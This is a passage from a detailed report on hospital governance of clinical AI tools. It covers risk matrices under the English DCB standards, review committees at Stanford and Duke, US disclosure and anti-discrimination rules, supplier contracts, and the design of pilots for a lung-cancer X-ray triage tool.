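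| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Severity depends on the harm and on how many patients suffer it. One patient's death is rated major, and several deaths are rated catastrophic. "Medium" likelihood means that the harm is possible, and "very low" means that its likelihood is negligible or nearly negligible. A risk score of 1 is acceptable. A score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit, and a score of 3 is tolerable only if further reduction is impractical. The team must reduce any risk that scores 4 or 5.

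A late diagnosis of lung cancer can kill, so the severity is major. The likelihood is the chance of harm, which is much smaller than the chance that an image goes missing. If the hospitals take 100,000 chest X-rays a year and one in 200 fails to reach the tool, 500 go missing. If one in 100 of those is suspicious, five patients a year go unflagged, and a radiologist will still find most of their tumours. Harm is possible, so the team rates the likelihood as medium, which combines with the major severity to give a score of 3.

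The team then adds controls, each with an owner and a test:

| Control | Owner | How the team tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows "not analysed" on any image without a result | Supplier | Send files the tool can't open and look for the label |
| Software compares X-rays taken with results returned every hour, and alerts the imaging team to a gap | Archive manager | Disconnect the tool in a test system and time the alert |
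| Radiologists read "not analysed" images in their normal order, not last | Lead radiologist | Check reading times for a sample |
| Staff send a test image whenever they install or replace a machine | Head of radiography | Check the log for each machine |

The matrix is too coarse to show some of the improvement. If the controls bring the likelihood down from medium to low, patients are safer but the score is still 3. The score falls to 2 only if the likelihood is very low, and the team needs test results to support that rating. Teaching staff that a blank isn't a clear result would help, but it is a weaker control than the label because it depends on memory.

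A longer fault needs its own entry. If the connection fails unnoticed over a weekend, several patients could be harmed, so the severity is catastrophic. With a low likelihood, the score is 4 and the hospitals can't go live. The hourly alert might reduce the likelihood to very low and the score to 3, but the team would still have to show that no further reduction was practical. It could not show that here, because the supplier could make the reading list return to its usual order whenever the connection fails. In the children's records case, three of the seven hazards stayed at 3, each with a short justification, one being that only a new law would reduce the risk further.

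A hazard can also go uncontrolled when the supplier and the hospital each expect the other to control it. The supplier's log may list "staff check for unprocessed images" as a control that the hospital must provide, while the hospital assumes that the software gives a warning. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* therefore tells providers to implement any controls the supplier transfers to them. Concentric Health, which sells digital consent forms, makes this easier with its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The template has a section for the controls that the hospital must put in place, which the hospital can fill by filtering the supplier's hazard log. The five hospitals could ask any supplier for a list of these controls.

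The hazard stays in the log after launch. Suppose one hospital replaces an X-ray machine and nobody sends a test image. The archive doesn't recognise the new machine's name, so images from that machine don't reach the tool. The hourly check would detect the problem, but the safety officer would still have to record the incident, find out why staff skipped the test and reconsider the "very low" rating. If the score goes back up to 3, the managers who accepted the risk have to decide again whether to accept it.

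Risk scores from different organisations may not be comparable. TEWV rates its risks from low to very high and RDaSH uses its own risk framework, so a hospital can't simply copy the supplier's numbers into its own log.

### How often the safety case is missing

Many English hospitals have not done this work for the software they already use. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 reported 14,747 deployments of digital health products in total. Among deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had none on record. The typical hospital trust had both safety cases for about a quarter of its products.

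These figures are rough. One organisation reported 1,115 products and three trusts reported only three each, so they were probably not counting the same things. If a document is missing, the hospital can't show which hazards it considered or who accepted them, though that doesn't prove the product is unsafe.

The provider's share of the safety work may be weaker than the supplier's. James Paget University Hospitals' *FOI reply 3195* reports 29 systems with a safety case only from the supplier and one with a safety case only from the trust. The trust had the equivalent of one full-time safety officer.

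That is about average. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that a follow-up by the same researchers, published in August 2026, found 1.3 full-time officers per trust. Since the first study found an average of 107 products per trust, each full-time officer may have about 80 to look after. Officers often have other duties too. The researchers also blame poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective checks. Some organisations had refused the original request under an exemption for preventing crime, which suggests that they didn't know what clinical safety meant.

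There is less evidence on how many patients this harms. Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025) cites a BBC investigation that found 126 cases of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts, including three deaths. These figures don't show that a safety case would have prevented the harm. Oskrochi and colleagues mention a coding error in QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke, which meant clinicians had to review patients wrongly scored over seven years.

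A new tool's safety also depends on the older systems it uses. The X-ray tool relies on the hospitals' image archive, which may have no safety case of its own. RDaSH, for example, assesses older systems only when it renews them. If the archive lost images, that would cause the hazard described above, however well the supplier had tested its tool.

### The 2026 review of the standards

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies' current legal duty is only to "have regard to" the two standards, although NHS England calls them mandatory. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for standards that health bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has allowed these to bind IT suppliers too. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and carry only the older duty, but NHS England expects to use the new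 powers when it revises them.

The review began with 11 focus groups in 2025. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements compulsory, and many participants wanted lighter rules for lower-risk products. They also thought that the standards dealt poorly with AI and that organisations faced few consequences for ignoring them. In a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether the standards should still cover medical devices, whether people without a clinical registration could become safety officers, and whether older systems with a long record of use could be exempt from some requirements. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach.

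Whether DCB0129 continues to cover medical devices matters most for the X-ray tool. Its supplier already keeps a risk file under device law, so removing devices from the standard would spare it some duplicate work. But the hospitals would then need another way to get the hazard log, without which they can't tell which controls the supplier has left to them. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) explains that the standard was extended to devices because there was evidence that software in them needed a clinical risk assessment.

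The compliance studies recommend that a central body assess products, that each hospital manage its own risks, and that the Care Quality Commission enforce the standards. A central assessment would save hundreds of organisations from reading the same supplier's file, but it would miss local risks, such as radiologists at one hospital reading unflagged images last.

### What American record systems must disclose

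The closest American counterpart to the English requirements is a federal rule on electronic record systems. The health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, sets the criteria for certifying these systems. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use a certified system because they can lose Medicare income if they don't.

A 2024 rule, HTI-1, added a criterion on decision support that took effect at the start of 2025. If the developer of a certified record system supplies a predictive tool with it, such as a sepsis score, the developer must let users read a plain-language description of the tool. The rule lists 31 items for this description, including the intended use, uses the developer warns against, the training data, checks for fairness, test results and plans for updates. The developer must also publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks.

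Even where the rule applies, the developer may mark some items as unavailable, including tests on outside data, and certification doesn't mean that a tool is accurate. The rule normally doesn't cover an X-ray tool that the hospitals buy from another company and run alongside their image archive.

In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed removing these "model card" disclosure requirements as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5, and it took comments into early 2026. The proposal changes nothing until a final rule takes effect, so a hospital should check the current text of 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) before relying on it. Hospital reviewers need the information before they approve a tool, and without the rule they would depend on what the developer agrees to share. An argument for dropping the requirements is that busy clinicians probably seldom open the descriptions.

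For the X-ray tool, an American reviewer has to fill the gap by contract or by testing. The FDA's public summary often lacks results by patient group. The hospitals could make the purchase conditional on the supplier providing:

- test results by site, make of machine, sex, age and race, with the number of cases behind each
- the sources of the training and test images, and whether the two sets overlap
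- the product's known failures, and what staff see on the screen when each one happens
- notice of every update, with new test results if the algorithm has changed.

If the supplier refuses, the hospitals can run the tool on their own stored X-rays, which have radiologists' reports and later diagnoses. That would show how accurate the tool is on their patients, but not how it was built or what the next update will change. The hospitals would also have to do the hazard analysis themselves, and could use the English method. A supplier that already sells to the NHS should have a hazard log to share.

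## How a hospital committee reviews and decides

Once the supplier has answered the specialists' questions, the five hospitals still have to decide whether to use the X-ray tool and the note-drafting assistant. The governance committee normally makes that decision. A security expert can confirm that the assistant is hard to break into, but doesn't decide whether doctors need it or what else the money could buy. Neither American nor English law specifies how such a committee must work, so procedures vary, though the published ones have much in common.

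### From request to written decision

A clinician, a manager or a supplier can submit a request. The intake form should require them to name the problem, the patients, the product, who will see its output and what that person will do next. The last answer is often the most revealing, provided it is specific enough to check. If the form says "radiologists read flagged images within four hours" rather than "help radiologists", the committee can ask whether there are enough radiologists to do that.

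A coordinator then sorts the request by risk, so that the committee can spend its time on the tools that could hurt people. The Coalition for Health AI publishes a tool for this, updated in September (CHAI, 2026). Hospitals use it to rate an AI system as low, medium or high risk on patient safety and on technology and data, and each hospital sets its own tolerance for risk. The five hospitals might rate software that fills cancelled appointments as low risk and the X-ray tool as high. The assistant is harder to rate. A doctor checks every note, but the microphone picks up everything patients say, so its safety risk might be medium and its data risk high.

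A low-risk request may need only the coordinator's check and an entry in the hospitals' register of tools. For a high-risk request, the coordinator asks for reviews from data protection, clinical safety, security, finance and the department that will use the tool. The reviews can run at the same time, and the committee settles any conflict between them. For example, the data protection officer may want the assistant's recordings deleted the same day, while the safety officer wants to keep them for a month to investigate errors.

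*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the 2025 American guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, suggests that the committee include executives, along with experts in compliance and ethics, IT, patient safety, clinical work, cybersecurity and privacy. It also suggests including people the tools affect, such as staff and patients. A hospital can assign this work to an existing group. The five hospitals would want a member from each site, because their machines and CT queues differ. Anyone who built a tool or has invested in its supplier should leave the room for the vote.

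The committee can choose between four main decisions:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it could mean for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The problem is too small, the evidence is too weak or nobody can act on the output | No purchase while the CT queue is too long for earlier flags to help |
| Silent running | The tool looks useful, but nobody knows how accurate it is on local patients | Silent scoring of images at all five hospitals |
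| Pilot with conditions | Local accuracy is good enough, but the effect on care is uncertain | Use at two hospitals, for adult outpatients only |
| Approve | The risk is low, or a pilot has already answered the main questions | Use at all five hospitals, with a date for the next review |

The committee should record its decision in enough detail for someone who missed the meeting to apply it. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) recommends recording the approved use and patients, prohibited uses, the software version, the measures to monitor, and how to report incidents. The record should also name a clinical owner. In Ngwu's view, governance works only if someone has the information and authority to act when a tool starts to do harm.

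That is easy to lose when many groups share responsibility. A data brief on American hospitals (ASTP, 2025) reports that three-quarters had several groups accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing the review makes sense, but a radiologist who notices on a Friday night that the X-ray tool has stopped flagging anything needs one person to call.

### Stanford: most proposals stop early

Stanford Health Care in California requires an assessment of whether each AI system proposed for deployment there is fair, useful and reliable. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in unusual detail. The assessment has three stages, and a proposal can stop after any of them.

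In the first stage, the team considers what the tool is for and whether it is worth having. It maps the workflow, marks each point where the tool's output would change what someone does, and estimates the cost. Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, partly to find out where they disagree. In the second stage, the team plans the installation and names three owners, one from the clinical service, one who controls the budget and one responsible for the software. In the third, it designs the monitoring and the tests, which run from silent running to live use.

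The first stage also includes a simulation of how much good the tool could do given the number of staff available to act on its results. In the earlier X-ray example, the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and one image in 100 is suspicious. At 100,000 X-rays a year, it flags about 30 images a day, and 900 of the images it flags over the year are suspicious. If radiologists have time to read only 20 flagged images early each day, about 608 of those 900 get an early reading. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would add about 31 patients a year, while finding time for ten more early readings a day would add about 292.

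The requester gets a written report, and an executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders reviews the reports at a monthly meeting. If the assessors recommend against going ahead, they discuss what changes might alter their recommendation. Callahan and colleagues give the results of the first six assessments:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Projected finances | Moved to implementation |
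|---|---|---|---|
| Improving notes and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Detecting sepsis that starts in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
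| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |

Cost and scale largely determined which proposals went ahead. The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients for its cost, and the cancer proposal involved hiring full-time nurses to contact a small group. A larger hospital, or a committee that put more weight on the harm to each patient, might judge both differently. The billing tool went ahead even though the ethicists warned that it could raise patients' own costs. Stanford doesn't require a tool to make a profit, but it wants to know in advance who will cover a shortfall.

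According to *Enhancing Patient Care With AI*, Stanford Health Care's governance group assesses every new AI tool with this framework before adoption. In 2024 Stanford's assessment team could complete one assessment a month while working on two at a time, which implies about two months for each. Stanford aimed to bring three to five tools a year into use. It can also shorten the process. For example, when staff proposed using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team assessed only the ethical questions before a pilot.

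### Duke: a decision at every phase

Duke Health in North Carolina reviews algorithms through its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme. According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief quality officer for technology jointly lead the committee. Its other members include the chairs of separate groups on regulation, evaluation and implementation.

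An algorithm at Duke goes through four phases: development, silent evaluation (Duke's name for silent running), a test of its effectiveness in live use, and general deployment. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, organises its findings by these phases. In development, the team measures performance on past data. The developers must satisfy the reviewers before each new phase, so a model that did well on past data can still fail when live data arrive late or incomplete.

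Hussein and colleagues report that the programme oversaw 52 models when Duke published its framework. That count doesn't show how many proposals Duke turned down, how long its reviews took or whether patients did better.

Stanford's heavy first stage is useful to a hospital approached by more suppliers than it can handle, because it saves money on tools that would never have helped enough people. Duke's checkpoints are better suited to models that the hospital's own researchers build and keep changing. The five hospitals are buying finished products, so they could borrow Stanford's workflow diagram and staffing estimate, along with Duke's rule that silent running comes before live use.

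### The Joint Commission guidance and what followed

Most hospitals have nothing like Stanford's data science team. The Joint Commission and CHAI wrote their guidance, which they released on 17 September 2025, for organisations of all sizes. It has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and openness about the use of AI
- data security and limits on how others use the data
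- continued monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training.

The guidance covers how organisations use AI and doesn't judge the tools themselves. It suggests basing monitoring on how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performed badly. Hospitals should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork. They should report an unsafe recommendation, or a sharp drop in performance after an update, as they would any other patient safety event. The guidance gives few numbers, so a hospital still has to decide how often to check tools and how large a drop in performance to accept.

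In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks on eight areas, including supplier management, with basic controls and examples. A few days later the Joint Commission launched its voluntary AI certification. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any healthcare organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it, and the programme does not certify products.

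Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) was the first health system to earn the certification, which it announced in July. The Joint Commission evaluated its governance, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, staff training and openness with patients. The announcement doesn't include the number of tools the network had reviewed or refused. This kind of certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process, but patients and insurers would need other evidence to know whether the process catches bad tools.

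### The duty to look for discrimination

The guidance is voluntary, but American hospitals have a legal duty to look for bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly all hospitals receive it through Medicare or Medicaid. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include anything used to support clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to neural networks.

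Under the rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools in use that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties have applied since May 2025. The health department said at the time that what counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer has disclosed.

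The duty to search may not cover the X-ray tool. It clearly covers a sepsis score that uses the patient's age, but a tool that takes in only an image arguably has none of the listed inputs, even if it misses more cancers in women than in men. The general ban on discriminating through such a tool still applies. A committee that asks only about inputs could overlook a biased tool, so it should also ask for results by patient group. The rule doesn't explicitly require a hospital to test a tool on its own patients. Opponents have challenged other parts of the 2024 rule in court, so hospitals should check the current text.

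### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures on how hospitals test AI come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models in their record systems, according to MedTech Dive's report on a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that 44% had checked for bias.

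The 2024 results depend on whether hospitals are counted if they test some of their models or only if they test most of them. Healthcare Dive reports ASTP's figures for the looser count, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the stricter one.

| Hospitals using predictive models that reported | Any such evaluation, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
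|---|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | 82% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checking for bias | 74% | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | not given | 58.1% |

Testing seems to be spreading, but the evidence comes from hospitals' own reports. The association sends the survey to chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about health IT complete it. That person may not know what the radiology department has tested, and the answers don't show how good the tests were. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2,351 hospitals replied in 2025, a response rate of 55%, and more hospitals now use generative AI than the predictive models that the testing questions cover.

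Poorer and smaller hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI and less likely to test it. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Similarly, 56% of rural hospitals used it, compared with 81% of urban ones. Belonging to a larger health system raised the likelihood of adoption by about 27 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics. In the *Health Affairs* study, hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a system or built their own models were more likely to test locally, so a small hospital that buys a tool is less likely to find out whether it works there.

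### Whether committees slow good tools and favour rich hospitals

A review takes time and money whether or not the tool turns out to be good. If the X-ray tool finds cancers earlier, each month of meetings delays some patients' treatment. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, not counting the cost of a team like Stanford's. Hussein and colleagues found that published frameworks mostly suit large academic centres. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, says its members' difficulties include small compliance teams, staff turnover and weak bargaining power with vendors.

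Sorting by risk is the easiest remedy, because it keeps the appointment software out of a queue meant for diagnostic tools. It works only if the hospitals rate each tool correctly and review the rating when the tool changes. If they rate the assistant as medium risk and the supplier later adds a panel that suggests diagnoses, the old rating would let a diagnostic tool through on a light review.

Hospitals can also share the work. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes how the Health AI Partnership offers technical help and peer learning to safety-net providers, which treat many poor or uninsured patients. One team can read a supplier's file on behalf of 20 clinics. Each clinic still has to check whether its own staff have time to act on the alerts, but it can do that in a short meeting without data scientists.

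Outside assurance has so far done less for small hospitals. The first certificate went to New Jersey's largest health network. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology will start its own scheme with ten pilot sites in 2027. Both schemes examine how an organisation manages AI, so a small hospital must set up a process for this before it can qualify. Small hospitals would probably gain more if an independent body tested products and published the results by type of machine and patient group.

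A small hospital with no committee could still do the most important parts of a review: ask what staff will do with the tool's output, run the tool for a few weeks without using its output in care, and name someone who can switch it off. These steps don't justify months of delay at a large hospital.

### What the contract divides

The committee's conditions bind the hospital's staff, but they bind the supplier only if they are in the contract. That makes the best time to negotiate the period before the committee gives its final approval. A fair division might look like this:

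| | Supplier | Hospitals | Term to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tracks faults across all its customers and reports them | Check results on their own patients | Who provides the data, how often, and what result triggers a joint review |
| Updates | Gives notice, a list of changes and new test results | Decide whether to accept, and record the version in use | The right to delay an update or go back to the old version |
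| Harm | Pays if a defect in the software injures someone | Pay if they trained staff badly or used the tool outside its intended purpose | Compensation between the parties, any cap on it, and insurance |

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss during procurement who will be responsible for monitoring the tool, and to keep the right to audit how the supplier uses their data. They also suggest agreeing on who has rights over the tool's outputs and the local performance results. A supplier that controls those results could stop the five hospitals from warning others about a fault.

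Without such terms, most of the work stays with the provider. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, which describes the programme at UW Health in Wisconsin, concludes that the health system is ultimately accountable for safe deployment. Ngwu similarly argues that even if a vendor supplies updates, the institution remains responsible for authorising the tool locally and should keep its own record of the version in use.

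An injured patient can usually sue the hospital whatever its contract with the supplier says, but the contract affects how much the hospital can recover from the supplier. Suppose the X-ray tool's supplier caps its liability at £60,000, a year's fees, and a software defect leads to a £900,000 settlement. The hospitals or their insurers would pay the other £840,000. The committee's papers should include the contract's liability terms, because a committee that sees only the clinical evidence could approve the tool without knowing this.

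A new Product Liability Directive will make suppliers' direct liability to patients clearer in the European Union. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A supplier can be liable for damage from a defective update that it controls, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. If the hospital also used the tool badly, how it and the supplier divide the compensation still depends on national law and on what they agreed.

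## Designing a pilot that can support a decision

When the pilot of the X-ray tool ends, the committee will have to decide whether the group should pay for the tool at all five hospitals. Before designing the pilot, the project team should ask which results would make the committee say yes and which would make it say no. If no plausible result would change the committee's mind, the pilot will delay the rollout without informing the decision.

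The tool is supposed to get patients with lung cancer diagnosed sooner, which happens only if the images reach the tool, it flags the right ones, radiologists read those early, and the CT department can then scan the patients sooner than it otherwise would. *AI as an intervention*, an article on developing and testing clinical AI, recommends reasoning backward from patients' outcomes in this way. The pilot needs a measure at each step, because a gain at one step can disappear at the next. In LungIMPACT, the flags cut reporting time by 13 hours but didn't speed up diagnosis, so a pilot that measured only reporting time would have supported buying the tool.

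*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a randomised trial of software that checked records and gave staff feedback on sepsis care. The software raised compliance with a treatment standard from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in intensive care admissions or deaths.

### What each stage can show

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
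|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospitals' own past images | How many known cancers the tool flags on local patients and machines, and which settings suit the hospitals | Whether live images arrive complete and on time, and how staff respond |
| Silent running | How many images the tool would flag each day, how many never reach it, and its accuracy once patients have a diagnosis | Whether radiologists act on the flags, and whether care gets faster |
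| Supervised live use | Reading order, waiting times, extra scans, and how often radiologists overrule the tool | Rare harms and, without a comparison, whether the tool caused any change |

The first test is worth doing even for a certified product. Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026), in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, tried qXR, the LungIMPACT product, on 2,881 X-rays of Glasgow outpatients and patients referred by GPs, using the supplier's thresholds for finding suspected cancer. The tool flagged fewer than half of the images that radiologists, who couldn't see its output, judged urgently suspicious. The radiologists' suspicion isn't a diagnosis, so this doesn't mean that the tool would miss half of all cancers.

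The researchers then adjusted how the tool's scores were combined and tested the new version on images they had held back. It flagged 83% of the suspicious images and nearly a quarter of all images. Glasgow had enough staff to deal with flags on about 15% of images. With the threshold set to that limit, the tool flagged 60% of the suspicious images. The same threshold flagged 26% of images in a separate set that came mostly from inpatients, so a setting that suits GP referrals could produce more flags than staff can handle in a department that also uses the tool on its wards.

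Silent running shows the workload on live images. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran another product silently at seven Greater Manchester trusts for two months in 2024. The product can report 124 different findings, and each hospital must choose which ones move an image up the queue. The researchers compared 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs with those of 1,282 patients already known to have lung cancer. The last column below applies their results to a hospital that takes 2,500 X-rays a month.

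| Findings that move an image up the queue | Known cancers flagged | GP images flagged | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 most strongly associated with cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 9 |
| 32 chosen by local specialists | 95.9% | 21.6% | 18 |
| All 41 that the supplier and clinicians rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 32 |

The Manchester specialists settled on the 32. Compared with the shortest list, this setting catches 65 more of the 1,282 cancers and doubles the number of images that radiologists have to read early. The results also went into the clinical safety case. However, the researchers tested the setting on the same images they had used to choose it, so it may do less well on new patients. Glasgow did a better check by using held-back images.

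The accuracy measured in a silent trial is only as reliable as the diagnoses used to check the model's predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, in which researchers hid a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions. These predictions were easy to check because each child's discharge showed whether the model was right. For most diseases, the answer takes longer and costs more to find. Of the 75 studies in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, far fewer checked the model's output against clinicians' findings than reported technical scores. The review's lead researcher wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use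 in medicine*. But the review found no formal guidelines for running them, and a mandate would mean little until someone defines what a hospital has to check.

A hospital learns little about the note-drafting assistant by running it silently, so the live pilot has to answer more of the questions. In one pilot cited by Wang and Wang, reviewers checked 356 AI-drafted notes. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and in 5.3% an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Doctors edited 9% or less of the text in half of the notes. This could mean that the drafts were good or that doctors had stopped reading them closely. To tell the difference, the hospitals would have to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, and keep those recordings longer than the rest.

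### How many cancers are enough

Suppose the committee will accept the X-ray tool only if it flags at least 85% of lung cancers. Each of the group's two largest hospitals takes 2,500 chest X-rays a month, and about 1% are from patients who turn out to have the disease. A pilot of 10,000 images would include about 100 cancers. If the tool flags 90 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval, the range in which the true figure plausibly lies, runs from about 83% to 94%. Because the interval extends below 85%, the pilot can't confirm that the tool meets the requirement. If the tool flags 180 of 200 cancers, the interval runs from just over 85% to 93%, which is barely enough. Finding 200 cancers takes about 20,000 images, which would take eight months at one hospital or four months at both.

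Even in a pilot with 200 cancers, a tool that really does flag 90% of cancers has a more than 40% chance of flagging fewer than 180, and the committee would then reject a tool that meets its standard. Reducing that risk to about 20% takes roughly 360 cancers. Cancers may also be rarer than the team expects. In LungIMPACT, only 0.6% of X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). At that rate, one hospital would need 13 months to find 200 cancers.

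The same 10,000 images show how much work the tool would create. If its specificity is 85%, it wrongly flags 1,485 of the 9,900 images without cancer, compared with 90 correct flags. At one hospital, that comes to about 12 false flags a day, and about one flag in 18 is a cancer. Some of the false flags will show a different illness that needs treatment. Ngwu suggests estimating the number of confirmatory tests for each confirmed case. If radiologists dismissed nine in ten of the false flags on sight and sent the other 149 patients and the 90 with cancer for CT, the hospital would do 2.7 scans for each cancer flagged.

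That estimate depends on how radiologists behave, which can only be observed in live use. Staff in LungIMPACT said they dismissed most false flags quickly. But someone who dismisses a dozen false flags a day may start to dismiss correct ones too.

The team also has to wait for diagnoses. In LungIMPACT the median wait was about 45 days overall, but 177 days for the 33 patients whose X-rays had looked normal to both the radiologist and the tool. Three months after the X-ray, about three-quarters of those 33 patients still had no diagnosis. Because the missed cancers are diagnosed last, an early count makes the tool look better than it is. If the team follows every patient for six months, the four-month pilot at two hospitals takes ten months.

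The group can avoid most of this wait by testing sensitivity on past cancers before the tool goes live, as Manchester did. With 100,000 X-rays a year and a cancer rate of 1%, its archive should hold about 1,000 cancers per year. If the tool flagged 900 of these, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 88% to 92%. The group could then use the live pilot mainly to measure reading times, CT waits and extra scans.

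The choice of past cancers affects the result, however. Bramley and colleagues left out patients whose original X-ray report described no abnormality, so their 95.9% does not measure performance on tumours that radiologists miss. In LungIMPACT, 86 of the 558 cancers followed an X-ray reported as normal. The tool had marked something on 53 of those images, though not necessarily the tumour. The hospitals should start from the cancer registry and include every patient who had an X-ray in the months before diagnosis, whatever the report said.

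Even with 200 cancers, some subgroups may be too small to assess, since one hospital's oldest machine might account for only 20 of them. Adding several years of past cancers helps. Where the numbers are still too small, the team can examine each missed cancer individually and record that it doesn't know how well the tool works for that group. Wang and Wang found no usable measure of equity in any of the 17 studies they examined, and they treat this gap as uncertainty rather than evidence that a tool works equally well for everyone.

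### What to compare the results with

A team can check whether a tool meets a minimum sensitivity without a comparison group, but measuring whether patients get their scans sooner requires a comparison, and the result depends on what the team compares the pilot with.

The simplest design compares the months before and after a hospital introduces the tool. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals* reports a hospital study that compared August to December 2024 with the same months of 2025. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2% of patients X-rayed, while CT use barely changed. Comparing the same months removes the effect of the seasons, but a new referral policy or a new consultant could still affect the result. Without the patients' later diagnoses, it is also hard to tell whether the tool prevented unnecessary referrals or discouraged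 necessary ones.

SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025) describes a 12-month evaluation at NHS Grampian in Scotland, where an AI tool was part of a wider change to the cancer pathway. Patients started treatment after an average of 51 days, compared with 58 before. But according to Woznitza and colleagues, the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway, and only 68 patients had lung cancer. It was therefore unclear how much of the seven-day improvement came from the tool.

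In a staggered design, also called a stepped wedge, every site starts without the tool and switches to it at a different time, in random order. The sites still waiting serve as the comparison. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a trial across nine Brazilian cities, with sites switching month by month. The researchers lock the software for the whole trial, because an update halfway through would combine two versions of the tool in one result.

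The five hospitals could do the same, with one switching every two months. Managers tend to like this design because every site gets the tool, but this committee would have installed it everywhere before learning whether to buy it. With only five sites, an unrelated event at one of them could also distort the result.

LungIMPACT randomised days at each hospital. The tool moved suspicious images up the reading list on some days and not on others, so busy and quiet days were spread across both groups. Patients did not have to give consent, but notices in the departments explained how to opt out, and one person did. Radiologists could see the tool's marks every day, so only the reading order differed. Switching by day suits an X-ray tool because the order of a list is easy to change. It would suit the assistant badly because doctors who have got used to dictating can't easily switch back on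 some days, so the hospitals could randomise doctors instead.

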